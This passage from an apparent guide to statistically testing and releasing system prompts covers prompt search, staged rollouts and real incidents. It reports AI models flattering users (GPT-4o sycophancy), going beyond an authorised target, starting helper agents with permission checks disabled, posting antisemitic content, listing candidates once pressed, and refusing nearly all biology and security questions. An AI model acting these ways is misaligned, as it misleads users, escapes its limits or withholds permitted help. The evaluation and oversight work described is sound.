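In all 12 settings that Jawad and colleagues tried, CRISP found a prompt that passed, including the four in which CPS found none. Every chosen prompt stayed within its limit on new data. But with GPT-4o mini and a 10% limit, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless messages, compared with 16% for the CPS prompt. A deployer could run both methods and keep the more useful prompt if they split the failure probability δ between the two methods.

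Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP test on 50 random splits of the data, with limits of 20% and 30%. Of the 100 searches, one found no acceptable prompt, and the other 99 each found a prompt that stayed within the limit on the test messages. The guarantee requires this only 90% of the time. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, well below the limits, so the method is conservative and probably sacrifices some usefulness. The splits came from one pool of messages, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the mix of messages changes or when people rephrase a blocked message until it gets through.

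Long searches may not be necessary. In one run with a 20% limit, the first rewrite passed but allowed only 48% of the harmless certification messages. After ten rounds, the best prompt allowed 81%, and 30 more rounds didn't improve on it.

### Spending runs on promising prompts

An evaluator with a fixed list of prompts can save money by dropping weak ones early. Statisticians call the search for the best option in such a list best-arm identification, after gamblers who try several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to find the best one. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The evaluator either maximizes the chance of finding the best prompt within a fixed budget, or uses as few runs as possible to reach a fixed level of confidence in the choice.

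*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the fixed-budget version to prompts. One of its methods, sequential halving, divides the budget equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the prompts after each round. The table shows how it would allocate 3,200 runs among 32 prompts.

| Round | Prompts left | Runs per prompt | Total runs per surviving prompt |
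|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 140 |
| 4 | 4 | 160 | 300 |
| 5 | 2 | 320 | 620 |

If the evaluator divided the budget equally, each prompt would get 100 runs, and an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 4 points. With sequential halving, the standard error is 1.6 points for the two finalists. The first round is very noisy, but a good prompt only has to finish in the top half. If one prompt had 90% accuracy and the other 31 had 80%, the better prompt would reach the second round about nine times in ten.

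On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, sequential halving and a similar method chose prompts that scored 3% to 16% better on average than those from simpler methods with the same budget. Those models are now old, but the approach doesn't depend on the model. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists several newer versions, including one that works without labelled answers. The winner's curse applies to all these methods because they keep prompts partly on the basis of early scores, so the evaluator needs fresh questions to estimate how good the final prompt is.

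### Why the best tail costs more to find

Finding the prompt with the fewest severe failures usually takes many more runs than finding the one with the best average, because most runs contain no severe failure. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one prompt fails half as often as another. This takes about 200 runs of each prompt if the failure rates are 20% and 10%, but about 4,700 if they are 1% and 0.5%.

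CVaR is hard to estimate here because failures are rare, not because CVaR is inherently noisy. If losses were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error of the 95% CVaR would be less than half that of the mean. But when nearly all outputs are equally good and a few are dangerous, the estimated CVaR depends on how many dangerous ones appear in the test.

Sequential halving does badly when failures are rare. If the first round runs each prompt 20 times, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of showing no failures, so the round would drop prompts almost at random. Larger tests can have the same problem. If 36 prompts all failed in 0.5% of outputs, about 13 of them would have no failures after 200 runs each, and the evaluator could mistake any of these for the safest.

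Researchers have adapted best-arm methods to tail measures. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives an elimination method for finding the arm with the lowest CVaR using a fixed number of samples. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) covers the fixed-confidence version for CVaR, VaR, and a weighted sum of CVaR and the mean. As the required confidence approaches 100%, the average number of samples its method needs approaches the theoretical minimum, which is still high when severe failures are rare.

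Eliminating prompts by their mean loss takes fewer runs but can discard the safest prompt. After 20 runs each, the pharmacy's prompt A would have a lower mean loss than prompt B about 94% of the time, although A recommends dangerous doses 20 times as often. An evaluator concerned with tail risk could instead use the early rounds only to drop prompts that are clearly unhelpful or have already failed badly, then test the rest for risk on new queries. With fewer prompts left, the Bonferroni correction is smaller, which also makes this last test more precise.

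## Deciding what to put in front of users

Even a well-tested prompt can fail with real users, so deployers often release changes in steps. They first test the new prompt offline on stored queries and on a regression set, which contains queries that earlier versions got wrong. Experts then try the system by hand. Next, deployers run an A/B test, in which a small random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. After the full release, deployers monitor the outputs and can roll back to the previous prompt.

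### What each step can catch

| Step | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Drops in average quality, common errors | Rare errors, and behaviour that no test measures |
| Regression set | Old faults that return | New faults |
| Expert review | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to score | Rare errors, because experts read few outputs |
| A/B test | Problems with real queries or the live software | Rare errors, and harm that users don't notice |
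| Monitoring | Errors that appear only at full volume | Errors that the alarms don't cover |

A regression set should be run repeatedly. If an old fault appears in 10% of runs, the evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. A perfect score is also weak evidence about other queries if the deployer edited the prompt until it passed the set.

Releasing to a small share of traffic limits how many people a bad prompt can harm. Suppose a system handles a million conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 10,000. A full release would give 100 people a bad answer each day, while a release to 1% of traffic would give one. But by the 3/n rule, it takes three days without a failure at 1% of traffic to rule out that failure rate, and 300 days to rule out a rate of one in a million. These figures assume that the deployer checks every conversation and misses no failures.

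### Why an A/B test can approve a harmful prompt

Suppose the online pharmacy tests a new prompt on 10,000 customers and the old one on another 10,000. The new prompt raises the share of satisfied customers from 80% to 82%, but it also raises the rate of dangerous doses from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so about nine more customers get dangerous advice. Even if all nine complain, they lower the satisfied share by only 0.09 percentage points, well below the comparison's standard error of about 0.6 points. The pharmacy would still choose the new prompt if it compared only satisfaction.

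A larger test wouldn't help, because the gain in satisfaction would still outweigh the complaints. The pharmacy has to count dangerous doses separately. If someone checks the answers, it would expect to find ten with the new prompt and one with the old, which is a large enough difference to cause concern. A failure that affects 1 in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in the test.

Users may also like a bad answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update changed the model, not a prompt, but the release steps were much the same as for a prompt change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test liked the update, though some expert testers thought the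 model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault because it looked at the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had used as a new training signal. Good results therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked, but did not show that pleasing users was good for them. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

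OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the update reached a great many people within a few days. The sycophancy was common enough to show up quickly in user feedback, but a severe error in one conversation in 100,000 probably would not have shown up as quickly. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results are good.

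### Instructions that went wrong

A single line in a system prompt can lower output quality without weeks of testing detecting it. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that multiple weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While investigating user complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

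A drop of this size is easy to miss. If the old and new prompts give different results on 10% of tasks, a 3-point drop has only about a one-in-four chance of being statistically significant in a test with 200 tasks. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 900 tasks. An evaluator who runs many tests will also sometimes see a drop by chance when there is no real one. Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran, but the drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

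Two other changes had affected Claude Code in the preceding weeks. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change after 34 days. The other change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic reported the same difficulty with three bugs in 2025.

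Logs of a system's actions may give a clearer signal than complaints. LeadDev describes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, attributed to Stella Laurenzo of AMD. It found that the agent had shifted from reading files before acting to editing them sooner. A deployer could track a measure like this automatically, although it wouldn't identify the cause of a change.

Testing the system prompt is not enough if other software can add to it. xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update to upstream code on July 7, 2025 unexpectedly added deprecated instructions. According to eWeek, one described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of users' posts. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised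 Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

A deployer can guard against this by recording the exact text that reaches the model and stopping a release if that text differs from the tested version. Ordinary test queries might not have exposed the fault, because an instruction to match the user's tone looks harmless when the user is polite. Better instructions may not have fully solved the problem either. Days later, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour with the system prompt, and he blamed the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

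### A known failure that stayed online

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it. In 2024, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners was recommending illegal conduct. Ten Markup staff members separately asked it whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, and it told all ten that landlords didn't, although refusing such tenants is illegal in the city with few exceptions.

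The chatbot did not always make the error. It had given one Markup reporter the right answer, and Quartz also got the right answer when it asked the same question later. Ten wrong answers out of ten are compatible with a system that is right in up to 26% of runs. An official who tried the question once could therefore have seen a correct answer and concluded that the problem was solved.

Satisfaction ratings might not have revealed the fault. A landlord who wants to turn away tenants with vouchers may be pleased with the chatbot's answer, while the tenants who suffer from it never rate the chatbot.

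New York City left its malfunctioning chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a mayoral adviser who compared it to the early days of the navigation site MapQuest, which had improved with time. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that almost two years later a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and planned to shut it down. Deployers can avoid such delays by deciding before launch which failures will trigger a rollback and who can order it.

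### Testing the version that users get

A test result applies to one configuration of a system, including its system prompt, filters and search tools. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated.

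McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its API, the interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. If so, missing safeguards don't explain the errors.

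Anthropic's own tests had looked far better. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts. But those prompts tested whether the models refused harmful requests, such as writing misinformation, and helped with legitimate ones, not whether a registration deadline was right. In another test, with more than 200 questions in three wordings each, the models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Searching makes an up-to-date answer more likely but doesn't ensure a correct one.

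Companies had raised the same objection to API tests in 2024, and retesting showed that they were partly right. For Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, reporters asked the consumer versions of four chatbots six voting questions. The API versions of Claude and GPT-4 had given wrong answers about whether Texas voters could wear a hat supporting a candidate, while the consumer chatbots were more accurate. But neither Claude nor ChatGPT sent users to voting websites, as their makers had promised they would.

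The product can also change during a test. Around February 2, 2026, halfway through the study for States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), Google's AI search began replacing its written election answers with lists of links. The written answers returned on some later days. They had mentioned an official state election site 55.6% of the time and the lists never did, so an average over the whole study would have described neither version.

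Outside testers can help by comparing configurations. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), biosecurity researchers tested OpenAI's model with different safeguards. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, while versions with all the safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused even without the filters. The model's own refusals matter because filters can be off in practice. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an 11-month gap in safeguards.

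### What system cards report

AI companies publish a system card with most major models that describes how they tested the model and what they found. In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic generally averages capability scores over five trials at the default sampling settings, according to Digital Applied (2026). Averaging makes the score more precise but hides how much the model's results vary between trials.

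Some scores also come from more than one model. On Terminal-Bench, a coding test, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through.

The cards often report safety results as rates over a set of prompts. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Publishing both is good practice, because a company can improve either rate at the expense of the other. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include tests with challenging prompts, performance in cases that users had flagged, and forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment. No heading in its chapters on safety, robustness and alignment concerns variation between runs of the same request or the worst result from several runs.

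A very low rate is hard to interpret without its sample size and denominator. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases", compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/n rule, the highest true rate consistent with that 0% depends on the number of trials. OpenAI says that Sol ran without production safeguards but doesn't say in that comparison whether Astra did. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* lists a rate below 0.01% for Claude Mythos 5.1 starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. If that is a share of tasks, a service that runs a million tasks a day could have up to 100 cases a day.

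A system card also can't show how a model will behave under a deployer's own system prompt. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to Claude.ai's system prompt largely fixed this. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that Claude.ai's safety instructions again improved the responses. A company that uses its own prompt doesn't automatically get those instructions, so it has to repeat the tests.

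### Setting limits for different uses

The acceptable failure rate depends on how bad a failure is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people use the system and whether a person checks the outputs first. Princeton University's recommendations, for example, accept moderate reliability in coding assistants, whose output people review, but not in automated customer service. A deployer can combine these factors by deciding how many harmful failures to tolerate in a month:

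Highest failure rate = tolerated failures / (conversations × share of failures that review misses)

How many failures to tolerate depends on how severe and how reversible they are. The table uses invented numbers for a pharmacy with 100,000 conversations a month. The last column shows how many independent trials without a failure are needed to support each limit, according to the 3/n rule.

| Failure | Tolerated per month | Share that review misses | Highest failure rate | Clean trials needed |
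|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 500 | 100% | 0.5% | 600 |
| Wrong refund, which staff can reverse | 100 | 50% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Dangerous dose, no review | 1 | 100% | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| Dangerous dose, pharmacist checks every answer | 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 30,000 |

If a pharmacist catches 90% of dangerous doses, the model needs a tenth as much testing. If the pharmacist catches only half, the acceptable rate of dangerous doses in the model's output falls to 0.002%, so the pharmacy would have to measure the catch rate.

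The formula gives a pharmacy with ten times as many customers a limit ten times as strict. This makes sense for capping total harm, but a given failure rate poses the same risk to each customer at either pharmacy, so looser limits for small deployers would give their customers less protection. A deployer can avoid this by also setting a maximum failure rate per answer that doesn't depend on volume.

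The same problem arises in a staged release. If the pharmacy released to 1% of traffic and tolerated one dangerous dose a month, it could accept a failure rate of 0.1%, which takes only 3,000 clean trials to support. It could start much sooner, but it would be using its first customers to test for a danger it hadn't ruled out.

### Hard thresholds and the cost of refusing

A release that fails a hard threshold does not go ahead, whatever its benefits. Such thresholds are useful partly because people judge evidence differently when they want to launch. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease about GPT-4o against good numbers, and it had no rule requiring it to act on that unease. Some failures also seem to call for a strict rule. In an NPR test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts, often once the user claimed to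 be in a hurry. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time", as Bot Mutiny reports.

No test can establish that a rule works every time, and trying to make it work almost every time can make a system much less useful. Anthropic told NPR that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a one-week sample. A filter that blocked all of those conversations but also wrongly blocked 1% of the others would block about 100 harmless conversations for each one that contained such a request.

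*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. Such excessive caution may prevent some misuse, but it also keeps students, doctors and people defending computer systems from getting help.

Weighing harms against each other makes the losses from a stricter prompt visible. Suppose a stricter pharmacy prompt prevents 100 dangerous doses per million conversations but refuses 20,000 more harmless requests. It is worth using if a dangerous dose is more than 200 times as harmful as a needless refusal, which seems likely if most refused customers can call a pharmacist. If many of them are asking urgent questions at night, the stricter prompt could do more harm than good.

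A hard threshold is still safer for severe and irreversible failures, because a persuasive estimate of the benefits could otherwise justify almost any risk. The deployer can add a second threshold for needless refusals so that a prompt can't pass just because it makes the model avoid questions.

That second threshold should apply to each group of users. In the nonprofit's election test, 32% of answers to Spanish questions about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If 5% of users asked in Spanish, the overall rate would be about 15%, and the system would pass a 20% limit despite its 32% rate in Spanish.
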